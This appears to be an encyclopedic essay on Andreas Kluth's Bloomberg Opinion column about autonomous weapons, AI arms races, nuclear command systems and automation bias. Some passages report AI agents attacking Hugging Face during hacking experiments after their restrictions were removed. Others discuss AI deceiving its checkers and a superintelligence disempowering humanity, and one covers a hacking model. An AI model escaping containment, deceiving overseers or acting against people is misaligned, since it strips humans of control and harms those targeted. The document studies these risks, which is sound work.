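# Andreas Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column on geopolitics, AI weapons and arms control

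## Who Andreas Kluth is and what his column covers

Andreas Kluth is a journalist who writes a column on US diplomacy, national security and geopolitics for Bloomberg Opinion, Bloomberg's commentary section. He writes mostly about wars, alliances, nuclear weapons and the conduct of American presidents. Kluth (2024) turned to artificial intelligence in a March column, *Don’t Fear AI in War, Fear Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that the danger lies in machines that kill without a person's approval and that the United States should back a ban on them.

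Kluth became a columnist late, after a banking job and many years of anonymous journalism. According to Zócalo Public Square's *Andreas Kluth*, a profile from the time of his first book, he was born in New York, moved to a suburb of Munich, and later studied at Williams College and the London School of Economics. He left an investment bank in London for The Economist in 1997 and stayed for two decades. His website lists postings there in London, Hong Kong, Silicon Valley, Los Angeles and Berlin. New York Journal of Books' *Andreas Kluth* says he covered finance in London, Asian business in Hong Kong, technology in Silicon Valley and politics in the American West. From March 2017 to February 2019 he was editor-in-chief of Handelsblatt Global, which published the German business daily Handelsblatt in English. He now writes for Bloomberg from near Washington.

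Kluth has covered the technology industry, but he is a generalist, and his career has not made him a specialist in weapons or software. He relies on experts for those subjects. In the AI column, his main source is Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### What an opinion column is

The Economist prints its articles without bylines. Kluth told Zócalo Public Square that this was sometimes empowering and sometimes frustrating, and that it was heady to write editorials in the magazine's "we". His Bloomberg columns carry his name, and the recent ones end with a notice that they reflect his personal views and not necessarily those of the editorial board or of the company and its owners.

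That notice matters for working out what Kluth thinks, because Bloomberg's editorial board publishes its own position in unsigned editorials. If the board published one about military AI, it would not be evidence of Kluth's view, nor is his column evidence of the board's. Bloomberg also treats reporting for its newsroom as a different job from writing an Opinion column. The author note to Black (2026), a column on munitions, describes Thomas Black as an Opinion columnist who was previously a Bloomberg News reporter.

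Kluth reports by interviewing and quoting officials and scholars, but as a columnist he chooses his facts to make a case. He also has little space, since the AI column runs to fewer than a thousand words. It is fair to judge such a piece on whether its reasons are sound, but less fair to expect it to answer every objection, as a policy paper would.

Bloomberg keeps the columns behind a paywall. On Bloomberg Law, the AI column cuts off partway through its third paragraph for non-subscribers. Most people who read Kluth for free do so in newspapers. Bloomberg licenses the columns to outlets around the world, including local papers, some through the distributor Tribune Content Agency. Non-subscribers can read the AI column's whole argument in West Hawaii Today, under the title *Don’t fear AI in war, fear autonomous weapons*. The Japan Times ran the column on 27 March 2024, two weeks after Bloomberg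 did.

Newspapers that reprint Kluth's column sometimes edit it. Bloomberg published one of his May 2026 columns as *Zombies Are Running the International System* (Kluth, 2026), a headline taken from the column's central image. Taipei Times (2026) printed the same piece with small changes of wording and without his footnotes. One of the omitted footnotes, which is fairly important for understanding how he thinks about bans, appears in the version that ran in a Philippine newspaper. In it, Kluth (2026) notes that more than 70 countries have signed a newer treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons outright, in force since January 2021, and judges that it has "no chance of success" without the nuclear powers and their allies.

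### Deterrence, law and alliances

The Japan Times' *Andreas Kluth*, the paper's page of his work, gives dates and short summaries for twenty columns between June 2023 and June 2024. Their subjects range from a Ukrainian fencer's refusal to shake a Russian opponent's hand, which he defends, to whether an army may target a dam. Business Standard's *Andreas Kluth*, a similar page at an Indian newspaper, shows him writing about climate change and national sovereignty in 2021 and about windfall taxes and Elon Musk in 2022. Three subjects recur, and he draws on each in his later writing about AI.

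Kluth's oldest subject is nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. In March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he was already writing about when and how Vladimir Putin might use nuclear weapons, in a column carried on *Andreas Kluth*, his page on the site of the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In August 2023 he took up Russia's ten-to-one advantage over the United States in tactical nuclear weapons, which are built for use on a battlefield. He thought American nuclear doctrine was still fundamentally sound, even though Putin was breaking nuclear taboos and China was enlarging its arsenal. So Kluth is not a pacifist, and he does not think states should simply give up dangerous weapons.

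He also supports international law, but his position here is more awkward because he has a low opinion of the institutions that are supposed to uphold it. At the start of November 2023, during the war in Gaza, Kluth (2023) wrote that the world had entered "another age of disunited nations". Later that month he defended international law, "warts and all", on the ground that even imperfect law makes many lives less brutal. The two columns are compatible, because he can think the United Nations useless in a given war and still prefer a world with rules.

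The better evidence that he means it comes from cases where the law worked against his own side. He firmly supports Ukraine, yet in January 2024 he wrote that seizing the Russian central bank's frozen assets to compensate Ukraine would be illegal and unwise. In April he wanted American military aid to Israel to depend on how Israel used the weapons. In May he argued that Washington would undermine the legal order it claims to defend if it scorned the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes war crimes.

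Kluth has become much more pessimistic about America's alliances. In June 2024 he worried that the country had many allies, "maybe too many". By September 2025 he was writing that the United States had exhausted its allies' goodwill and that they would not trust it again. That December, in *New US National Security Plan Is Based on Whims*, Kluth (2025) read the Trump administration's new strategy document more as a guide to the president's worldview than as a plan. In *It's the worst time to be an American ally*, written in 2026 after talks between Washington and Tehran had failed, he counted Russia, China and North Korea among the winners of the American war with Iran, and America's partners in Europe, Asia and the Gulf among the losers. He also argued there that alliances should deter wars and multiply a country's force if war comes anyway, but that they go wrong when a smaller partner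 feels safe enough to take risks that drag the larger one into a fight.

Kluth's "zombies" column of May 2026 brings together all three subjects. He argues that the institutions built after 1945 still hold meetings while the great powers ignore their purposes, much as the League of Nations lingered through the 1930s. He doesn't think money is the main problem, since NATO has plenty. His account of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows how he thinks such institutions collapse. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament in exchange for all other members promising not to acquire the bomb, and all may have civilian nuclear technology. But the nuclear powers are now upgrading their arsenals, so the other members feel cheated. America's allies doubt that it would defend them, and countries from Poland to South Korea have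 begun to debate getting a bomb, which would mean leaving the treaty. If Iran left too, its neighbours would reconsider their own plans.

This forecast is open to dispute, because countries that debate building a bomb may be far from building one, and the only withdrawal Kluth cites is North Korea's in 2003. But it clearly reflects his belief that limits on weapons last while the strongest states support them, and that those states have largely stopped doing so. Two years earlier, when he had a much more favorable view of American intentions, he had asked Washington to back a ban on autonomous weapons.

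Kluth's other work from 2026 covers similar subjects. In *America's amateur diplomats are set up to fail*, he complained that the president's envoys to Iran, a property developer and the president's son-in-law, at times seemed not to understand what Tehran was offering because they lacked nuclear expertise. *US foreign policy is now medieval* borrowed two political scientists' idea that Trump conducts foreign policy as a royal household would, to enrich a clique and raise its status. In *Race is the elephant in the room of US foreign policy*, Kluth looked for white Christian nationalism behind appointments and refugee quotas. In August, *Андреас Клут* on ИноСМИ, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, carried his column about America's shortage of munitions.

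### Arguing from history

Kluth regularly draws on history in his columns. He cites Metternich and Kissinger in a piece on amateur diplomats, the Tudors and Habsburgs in one on royal households, and the Suez crisis of 1956 in one on allies. His book *Hannibal and Me* draws lessons about success and failure from the lives of historical figures. He told Zócalo Public Square that readers had learned from such lives since Plutarch, until the last generation stopped. He faulted Hannibal for confusing tactics with strategy, and years later made nearly the same complaint about Trump, whom he called a masterful tactician in looking after himself but a woeful strategist for the country.

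Historical analogy makes Kluth's columns readable, but its weakness is that a writer can find a precedent for almost anything. Comparing the UN to the League of Nations is apt only if today's great powers resemble those of the 1930s in the relevant ways, and the comparison itself is not evidence that they do. The AI column depends on history more than most, since Kluth draws on the history of rifles and telegraphs to reason about algorithms.

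### How little of it is about AI

One of the twenty Kluth columns on The Japan Times' page is about AI. The newspaper selected those columns, so they don't give an exact rate for all his work, but other selections also suggest that he rarely writes about AI. The pages of Business Standard, NDTV and the Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat together show 21 more columns, none of them about AI, though many date from 2022 or before, when few foreign-policy columnists were writing about it. His 2026 columns on zombies, allies, envoys, royal households and race don't discuss AI either. The closest is a passing remark in the column on royal households, where Kluth lists letting China have state-of-the-art American microchips among the things Trump has done against the national interest.

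The piece is best read as a foreign-policy writer applying his existing views on deterrence and law to a weapon his column had not covered before. One short piece is not enough evidence to credit him with a doctrine.

### Autonomous weapons, the human in the loop and arms control

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. Campaigners and journalists often call them killer robots. The classification depends on whether a human makes the decision to strike, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. A fairly crude device that picks its own targets would therefore qualify, while an advanced drone that a pilot steers from a screen would not.

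A human is "in the loop" when a machine cannot use force until a person authorises it. Kluth (2024) gives the example of a fighter pilot flying amid a swarm of drones, which use sensors and AI to find enemy air defences or ground troops but destroy them only with her permission. If the drones would instead fire unless she stopped them in time, she would still be supervising them, but she would no longer be in the loop in this sense, because they could kill without her permission.

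Arms control covers agreements between states that limit which weapons they hold or how they use them, though not necessarily by eliminating the weapons. A ban is the strictest form, since it sets the permitted number at zero. New START, which the United States and Russia negotiated in 2010, capped deployed nuclear warheads at 1,550 and left roughly 3,500 more in reserve, according to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). It expired in February 2026, and Kluth was referring to it when he wrote that the last such agreement between the two countries had lapsed. These agreements usually rely on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying.

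The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Kluth gives landmines as an example. Governments also discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, and it was the forum he had in mind when he proposed a ban. He did not put it on his 2026 list of zombie institutions. The United States, Russia and China, the three powers he blames most for paralysing the UN, all belong to the CCW.

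## Gradual change, US-China rivalry and AI doom

Kluth opens the March 2024 column by asking whether AI's effect on warfare will be apocalyptic or evolutionary. He hopes it will be evolutionary and thinks that is more likely, arguing mostly by comparison with older technologies.

His example of a sudden change is Prussia's defeat of Austria at the Battle of Königgrätz in 1866, which decided that Berlin rather than Vienna would unite Germany. In West Hawaii Today, he attributes the victory largely to the Prussians' breech-loading guns, which soldiers could load quickly at the rear of the barrel while lying down. The Austrians had to stand to load theirs at the muzzle, which took longer.

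Kluth's argument rests, roughly, on a contrast between AI and a single weapon such as a better gun, which one army has and the other lacks. The gun can win a battle, but the loser can see what beat him and get his own, so the advantage doesn't last. If AI were that kind of technology, Kluth writes, the United States or China might hope for military preeminence "for a fleeting moment". But he thinks AI is more like the telegraph, the internet or electricity, an infrastructure that gradually changes everything, including fighting. Armies adopt it one task at a time, first to sort satellite images and later to guide the drones that fly beside a pilot, so there is no single day on which a country "gets" AI. This seems to imply that neither power should expect to win by getting there first, though Kluth doesn't say so himself.

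### Rifles, railways and electricity

Königgrätz is a less tidy example than Kluth suggests. Prussia had been issuing its breech-loader since the 1840s, so Austria had many years to copy it but didn't. In 1870 France fought Prussia with a better breech-loader and lost. A discrete weapon can therefore give an edge for much longer than a moment if the rival is slow to copy it, but the side with the better weapon can still lose.

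The railways are a bigger problem for Kluth's argument. In 1866 Prussia brought its armies to the frontier along five lines, while Austria depended mainly on one. Both countries had railways, which are infrastructure in Kluth's sense, but Prussia got more out of them. So even if AI is infrastructure, a country might still gain a military lead from it.

The claim that AI is infrastructure has held up fairly well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), who argues for AI arms control, describes how the US military used AI in its war with Iran. Palantir's data platform Maven, working alongside Anthropic's Claude model, supported the whole process of finding and hitting targets. The Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks the press exaggerated AI's role. He also notes that striking so fast ran down American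 stocks of some munitions, and that AI provided no good solution when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a small number of mines and drones. AI here looks a lot like electricity, which is useful nearly everywhere but limited by whatever else is scarce.

However, although Kluth contrasts AI with guns, particular AI models can give the kind of brief edge he associates with guns. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to hack. According to Ferguson, it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, and combined several flaws in Linux to take full control of a machine. Naveen Krishnan, whom Ferguson quotes, thinks such a model favours attackers, because they need only one flaw while defenders must find and patch them all. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to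 18 months.

Several people who study the rivalry think the contest that matters is over who spreads infrastructure fastest, which could give the winner a lasting lead. Paul Scharre, the expert Kluth relies on, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, and noted that AI takes up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Charles Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that America is doing badly in this competition. He says that drone warfare needs advanced AI and constant feedback from combat units, and that the West depends on a drone industry that China and other potential adversaries dominate.

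If that is right, Kluth's premise still holds, but it offers little of the comfort he takes from it. A country could fall behind gradually, without a defeat like Königgrätz to alert it. The gap could then be much harder to close than a gap in rifles, because the country would have to change its factories and its army's habits as well as its equipment.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Kluth's view is furthest from that of people who expect one side to win outright. They speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", the term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a technological lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the China analyst Dan Wang on how this might happen. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cripple an enemy's command systems by hacking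 them, or it might improve itself, perhaps within weeks or hours, until nobody could catch up with its owner.

This is a stronger claim than people usually make for a weapon. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a critique of the idea that America should race for such a system, points out that people don't expect nuclear or biological weapons to guarantee control of the world. Even so, the idea became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that human-level AI was near and would arrive suddenly, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Biden administration tried to hold China back by restricting its access to chips. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan with "Winning the AI Race" in its title, which Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticised, arguing that neither country can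 achieve true dominance.

Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion colleague Hal Brands doesn't fully share his view. In his August 2025 column *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, Brands agrees with Trump that the race could be the century's most consequential contest, but complains that the president is giving away America's best advantages by letting China buy chips.

Wang's doubts support Kluth. China is behind, "but not by years", so if an American lab built a superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably soon follow. The United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a blunter version, asking how a lead of perhaps six months would put the winner in a categorically different situation.

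Believers in decisive advantage answer that six months is a very long time if the AI is improving itself. The dispute is mostly about speed. If each improvement still has to wait for chips, power stations and people willing to change how they work, a lead of a few months remains a lead of a few months. If it doesn't, electricity is the wrong comparison. Kluth says AI will transform things "gradually", but he gives no argument about self-improvement, and examples of AI reading satellite images can't settle the dispute. Bhide's *The Boring Truth About AI*, a similar piece written a month after Kluth's, compares AI to telephony and vaccines. The history he cites is a decent reason to expect slow change from technologies that people have to improve, but it is less informative about a technology that might do some of the improving itself.

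A country could also gain a dangerous edge without a superintelligence. Some analysts fear that AI could disable a rival's nuclear command networks or make missile defences good enough to blunt its retaliation, and that the first country to achieve this could coerce all the others. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, and warned that even if deterrence survives, AI could encourage riskier nuclear postures and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond. Kluth thinks nuclear deterrence basically works, so this possibility should worry him more than robots taking over the world.

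The rivalry could start a war even if Kluth is right that coming first wins nothing lasting, because governments may believe otherwise. A second Lowy Institute essay argues that states which see AI as winner-takes-all will race even when they think catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat worse. Niall Ferguson applies similar reasoning to China. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the bomb, and suggests that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, before its disadvantage gets worse.

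### How far behind China is

The answer depends on which part of AI one measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into computing power, models and applications.

America's lead is clearest in computing power. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes, so it can't produce top chips cheaply or in large numbers. Anthropic, which wants tighter US export restrictions, forecast in May 2026 that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it adopted them. Ferguson adds that China is ahead in generating electricity and builds data centres faster, which would matter more if chips stopped being the bottleneck.

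The gap in models is much smaller. In the late 2025 letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, Wang was sure that American reasoning models were more sophisticated than Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen, but he saw the Chinese labs following persistently, at a distance that varied. Their models are also open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, and they have found customers abroad, including some American technology companies. In June 2026, Niall Ferguson put the American lead in hacking ability at six months or more, since America had Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China did not. Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead somewhat, since American labs sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) also judges that China is behind in both foundation models and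 the hardware to run them, and concludes that Beijing would gain by slowing everyone else down, a suspicion that affects any US-China agreement.

It is hard to say who leads in applications, though China may well lead in drones. The evidence fits Kluth's expectation that neither country would keep a long lead in the technology itself, but it doesn't show that the two will end up equal in military power.

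Kluth returned to the rivalry in an October 2025 column that Taipei Times carried, but he didn't mention AI by name. He complained that the Trump administration had no China policy and hadn't decided whether to sell China America's best semiconductors and software or "to hog them". He also described China's near-monopoly on rare earths, which go into the magnets in American fighter jets, as leverage that Washington should have anticipated.

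### Kluth's answer to doom

AI doom is the view that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Kluth addresses it in his last paragraph. He writes that military innovation has increased risk ever since people tied stone tips to spears, and that so far we have mostly learned to manage the new dangers. He still sees hope, as long as humans, not bots, make "the final and most existential calls".

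The appeal to history is weak. Nobody would be making it if humanity had failed to manage one of these dangers, so our survival so far is little evidence that we will manage the next one. Kluth himself sounded much less reassured in August 2025, when he wrote on the 80th anniversary of Hiroshima that we may be closer to nuclear annihilation than ever, and that nobody he knew of had good ideas about where to go from here. That column mentions AI in one paragraph, as an "imponderable" that speeds up decisions and so makes human error more likely, especially when misinformation is also spreading. He had already worried about rushed decisions in 2024, so this is not evidence that he changed his mind about AI doom. The Japan Times lists twenty columns by Kluth from June 2024 to October 2025, and none of them is mainly about AI.

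Read narrowly, his condition about final decisions is a rule that armed forces must keep a human in the loop. International support for such a rule is growing in the case of nuclear launches. Even there, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) calls it necessary but "insufficient", because governments have no agreed definitions and no way of holding each other to account.

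But the main problem with the narrow reading is that most arguments for doom are about systems that act without anyone having granted them authority. A rule against officers delegating authority to AI would not stop an AI from breaking into computers or deceiving the people who check its work. On the broad reading, Kluth means that humans must stay in control of AI whatever it tries to do. Doomers would agree, but they doubt that we know how to do this, and Kluth doesn't explain how.

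The historian Matthew Lowenstein spelled out that doubt in a 2023 paper, which Niall Ferguson recounts. Lowenstein argues that a superintelligence would look after us if it valued humanity enough, but we do not know how to program one that does, and keeping people alive would take resources it could use for other things. This could go wrong even if no general gave AI control of weapons. Lowenstein compares humans to horses. The number of farm horses in America fell from a peak of roughly 20 million between 1910 and 1920 to 1.6 million in 1974. Engines replaced them over generations, without a battle or a decision to get rid of horses as such. Lowenstein fears that machines that no longer need us could do the same to humans, and faster. The analogy has an obvious gap, because horses didn't build engines and couldn't regulate them. Still, it shows that an evolutionary change can also be apocalyptic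 for those it harms.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise of all this. He was responding to several Anthropic employees who had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. Labs reply that their models will work out the missing steps by improving themselves, which he regards as a way to avoid technical detail. He does take nearer harms seriously. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 during experiments on a hacking test, and Newport blames the people who removed the agents' restrictions and contained them poorly. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this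 kind and thinks ordinary safety practices would prevent it.

Newport is right that a forecast of takeover should explain the steps in between, but some of his evidence is now out of date. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to get beyond basic demos. By June 2026 Niall Ferguson was describing Claude as "clearly better at coding than almost everyone", and Mythos's hacking went well beyond a basic demo. This doesn't show that a model can design a superior successor, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss as a rhetorical trick. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is suspicious because technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. They do benefit from that story, but we can't infer from their motives what the machines will be able to do.

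Kluth never says that superintelligence is impossible, but he would need something like Newport's argument to infer hope for humanity from a rule about weapons.

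## Why he sees autonomy as the danger

Kluth's case against autonomous weapons starts from a distinction between military AI that assists people, which he welcomes, and military AI that replaces them, which he opposes. A program that searches satellite photographs for tanks does work that analysts used to do, but an officer still decides what to do about the tanks. A drone that finds and destroys the tanks without human approval takes over the officer's job as well.

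His main reason is that he doesn't think software has the judgment that killing requires. In the West Hawaii Today copy of the column, he writes that we shouldn't "ever trust an algorithm to have adequate contextual awareness" to judge whether people in plain clothes are civilians or combatants. He also doesn't want AI to assess whether the deaths a mission requires are proportionate to its strategic aim. These tasks roughly match two rules in the law of war. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain.

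Kluth concludes that the "existential question" is mostly about how much autonomy we grant our machines, not about AI as such. He credits this idea to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. The directive covers weapons with a human in the loop, those with a human "on the loop", who can only stop an attack, and those that need no further intervention.

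The directive allows all three, provided that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can meet that standard by assessing an area and then releasing a weapon that works alone. Kluth takes his question from Scharre, but his answer is much stricter than the Pentagon's because he wants a human to give approval before the machine kills.

The word "ever" is hard to defend. Kluth concedes that humans are "notoriously bad" at telling civilians from fighters, and that an algorithm may make good decisions and minimise deaths. If a machine made fewer of these mistakes than soldiers do, his reason would support using the machine. Researchers could test this by showing soldiers and machines the same footage and counting the errors. AI has improved so quickly since 2024 that it would be rash to assume people will always make fewer.

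Kluth's argument is stronger on proportionality. There is no established correct answer to how many deaths destroying a bridge can justify, so it is hard to see how a test could show that a machine judges this better than a person. One could also argue that the decision should be left to someone a court can try afterwards. Kluth doesn't make that argument, but it fits his support for international law and would apply even to a machine that never misidentified anyone.

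He also warns that someone could write the code "to maximize suffering", and asks whether we would want Vladimir Putin or Hamas to deploy killer robots. This objection is partly to Putin and Hamas themselves, who can kill civilians with ordinary weapons. But autonomy does make atrocities somewhat easier, because soldiers sometimes refuse orders and a robot would refuse only if somebody had built it to.

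### Four cases

Kluth's examples range from software that only analyzes images to a system that could start a nuclear war. He doesn't say how much time a person would have to step in, so the times given here are rough estimates.

| | Who picks the target | Who approves | Time to object | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image analysis for Ukraine | AI flags troop movements, officers choose what to hit | Ukrainian commanders | Until the troops move on | A wasted strike, or dead civilians if nobody checks |
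| Drone wingman | The drones | The pilot | The drones wait for her, but the enemy may not | The drones kill the wrong people |
| Automated air defence | The software | An operator, or nobody in automatic mode | Perhaps 90 seconds, often less | A missile gets through, or the battery hits a friendly aircraft |
| Perimeter | Military planners, in advance | Nobody, according to Kluth, or a few duty officers | Unknown | Nuclear war |

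Image analysis looks the safest. Kluth compares the soldiers who use it to doctors whom AI guides through reams of X-ray data. But a doctor normally looks at the X-ray before operating, and an army may have too many images to look at each one. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, or about one every four minutes around the clock. Many officers can work in parallel, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone approved strikes carelessly, but it suggests that software that only assists could produce targets faster than a small staff can think about them.

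The wingman case has a similar problem. Kluth likes the arrangement partly because it frees the pilot to concentrate on the larger context of the mission, but a pilot doing that isn't studying each target. Kluth doesn't say whether she must approve every strike or could approve twenty at once. The Pentagon would still count her as in the loop if she selected a "specific target group", so "in the loop" covers both careful and fairly loose approval.

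Air defence is the exception Kluth allows. He writes that some systems already use AI because it is "faster and better than people are". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made the same point about Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield with some of its weapons in space. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes a podcast interview in which he said that a Chinese hypersonic missile might leave 90 seconds to respond, and that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at.

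Kluth's reasons for distrusting algorithms mostly don't apply to missile defence. Intercepting a warhead doesn't require telling civilians from fighters, and destroying it in space is unlikely to kill anyone. So his rule makes most sense for machines that kill people, which is how he words it. But the exception can't cover all air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

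### Is Perimeter fully automated?

Kluth uses Perimeter to show that the problem is older than AI. He describes the system as a "fully automated procedure" that launches nuclear strikes after an attack has killed the Kremlin's leaders. That description is probably too strong, and outsiders certainly don't know enough to confirm it.

Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, calls Perimeter an automated complex that the Soviet missile forces introduced in 1986, but adds that its capabilities are unknown and that most accounts of it come from rumours. By those accounts, sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack. If Russia then decides to retaliate, special command missiles take off and radio a launch order to the surviving missiles in silos and submarines. It isn't clear who or what makes that decision.

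A RAND paper on accidental nuclear war describes a system that can launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Such a system could still leave the decision to lower-ranking people. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who spent his career on nuclear command systems, visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s. A tribute to him in West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a handful of duty officers there who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. If that is right, Kluth's main historical example of a machine replacing people had humans in the loop.

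This correction doesn't remove his reason to fear a mistaken launch. Officers in a buried bunker who had lost contact with Moscow would know little beyond the sensor readings, so their approval might not be much of a check. RAND treats a false indication of attack by Perimeter as one of three main ways a nuclear war could start by accident. Kluth also says that the Russians are upgrading the system. This is plausible, since The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, though he was speaking generally.

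Kluth is less convincing when he says that Perimeter's purpose is "obviously" to convince an enemy that a first strike would fail. Moscow kept the system secret for years, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed its existence in 2011, according to Ryabikhin. Yarynich considered the secrecy stupid, because a system can't deter an enemy who hasn't heard of it. Perhaps Soviet leaders wanted to reassure themselves. If they trusted that retaliation would follow their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In that case the automation may have given humans more time to think, a benefit that a rule based only on the degree of autonomy would not take into account.

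### Automation bias

Kluth admits that keeping a human in the loop won't remove the danger. AI may speed up military decisions so much that people have no time to evaluate a situation, and under extreme stress they may "surrender to the algorithm". He calls this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment or other evidence contradicts it, and gives the example of drivers who follow their GPS into a pond.

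An undergraduate thesis tested the idea in a simulated nuclear crisis. The student gave 113 people five scenarios in which North Korea might be about to attack the United States. Each scenario had 25 early-warning indicators, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the risk and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI, although the student controlled its contents. After each of the first four scenarios, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

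Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without AI. In the remaining group, whose AI had made one glaring mistake in an earlier scenario, only 9.1% launched.

Those percentages amount to about 11 launches in the first group and three or four in each of the others, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and answering a survey is not much like commanding nuclear forces. No participants received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may be deference to any confident adviser. But other researchers have found automation bias in aviation, healthcare and military command, which makes the basic result easy to believe. The results from the group that had seen the AI fail also suggest that letting operators experience such failures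 in training could help, a remedy Kluth doesn't mention.

AI Frontiers disagrees, arguing that no political leader would let a machine decide on a nuclear launch or follow its advice against their own judgment. Leaders are confident in themselves, and voters would punish one who proposed it, since only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share this power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission holds it, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

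This argument is convincing about handing over the launch itself, but less so about deference to AI. Participants with a reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the risk, so the AI had changed their judgment rather than simply leading them to override it. A leader's judgment also depends on reports from lower levels, where machines may already have made many of the decisions. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists operational planning among the nuclear tasks AI could make more efficient, and warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

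Russia's missile warning system shows how much human judgment automation can remove, even without modern AI. Ryabikhin says its designers originally planned to let an operator assess satellite images of possible launches, but later dropped that step. They argued that highly trained professionals had developed the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. The system now raises the threat level automatically, and the operator can only argue that the warning is mistaken. Even a president who would never consult a chatbot about nuclear war might have to act on such a warning.

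AI Frontiers supports Kluth's point about speed. Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. Hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten, which would make it harder to question a machine, even for someone who wants to.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two years after Kluth's column, Anthropic fought to keep a rule much like his in its terms for the US military. Those terms had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The dispute mattered for autonomous weapons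 because the Pentagon's directive permits them.

Anthropic's reason differed somewhat from Kluth's. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. He offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. Amodei therefore objected to using such weapons now, while Kluth opposes ever using them. Amodei's position is easier to defend because it depends on how current models perform, but it may not last, because much of his objection would disappear once the weapons became reliable.

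Kluth fears a machine that kills without an officer's permission. Michael's worry was almost the reverse, that a machine would fail to act when an officer needed it. He told Fortune (2026) that he had imagined the software going down in the middle of a fight, or "some guardrail" or refusal leaving American troops at risk. An army can reasonably fear this from software it doesn't control.

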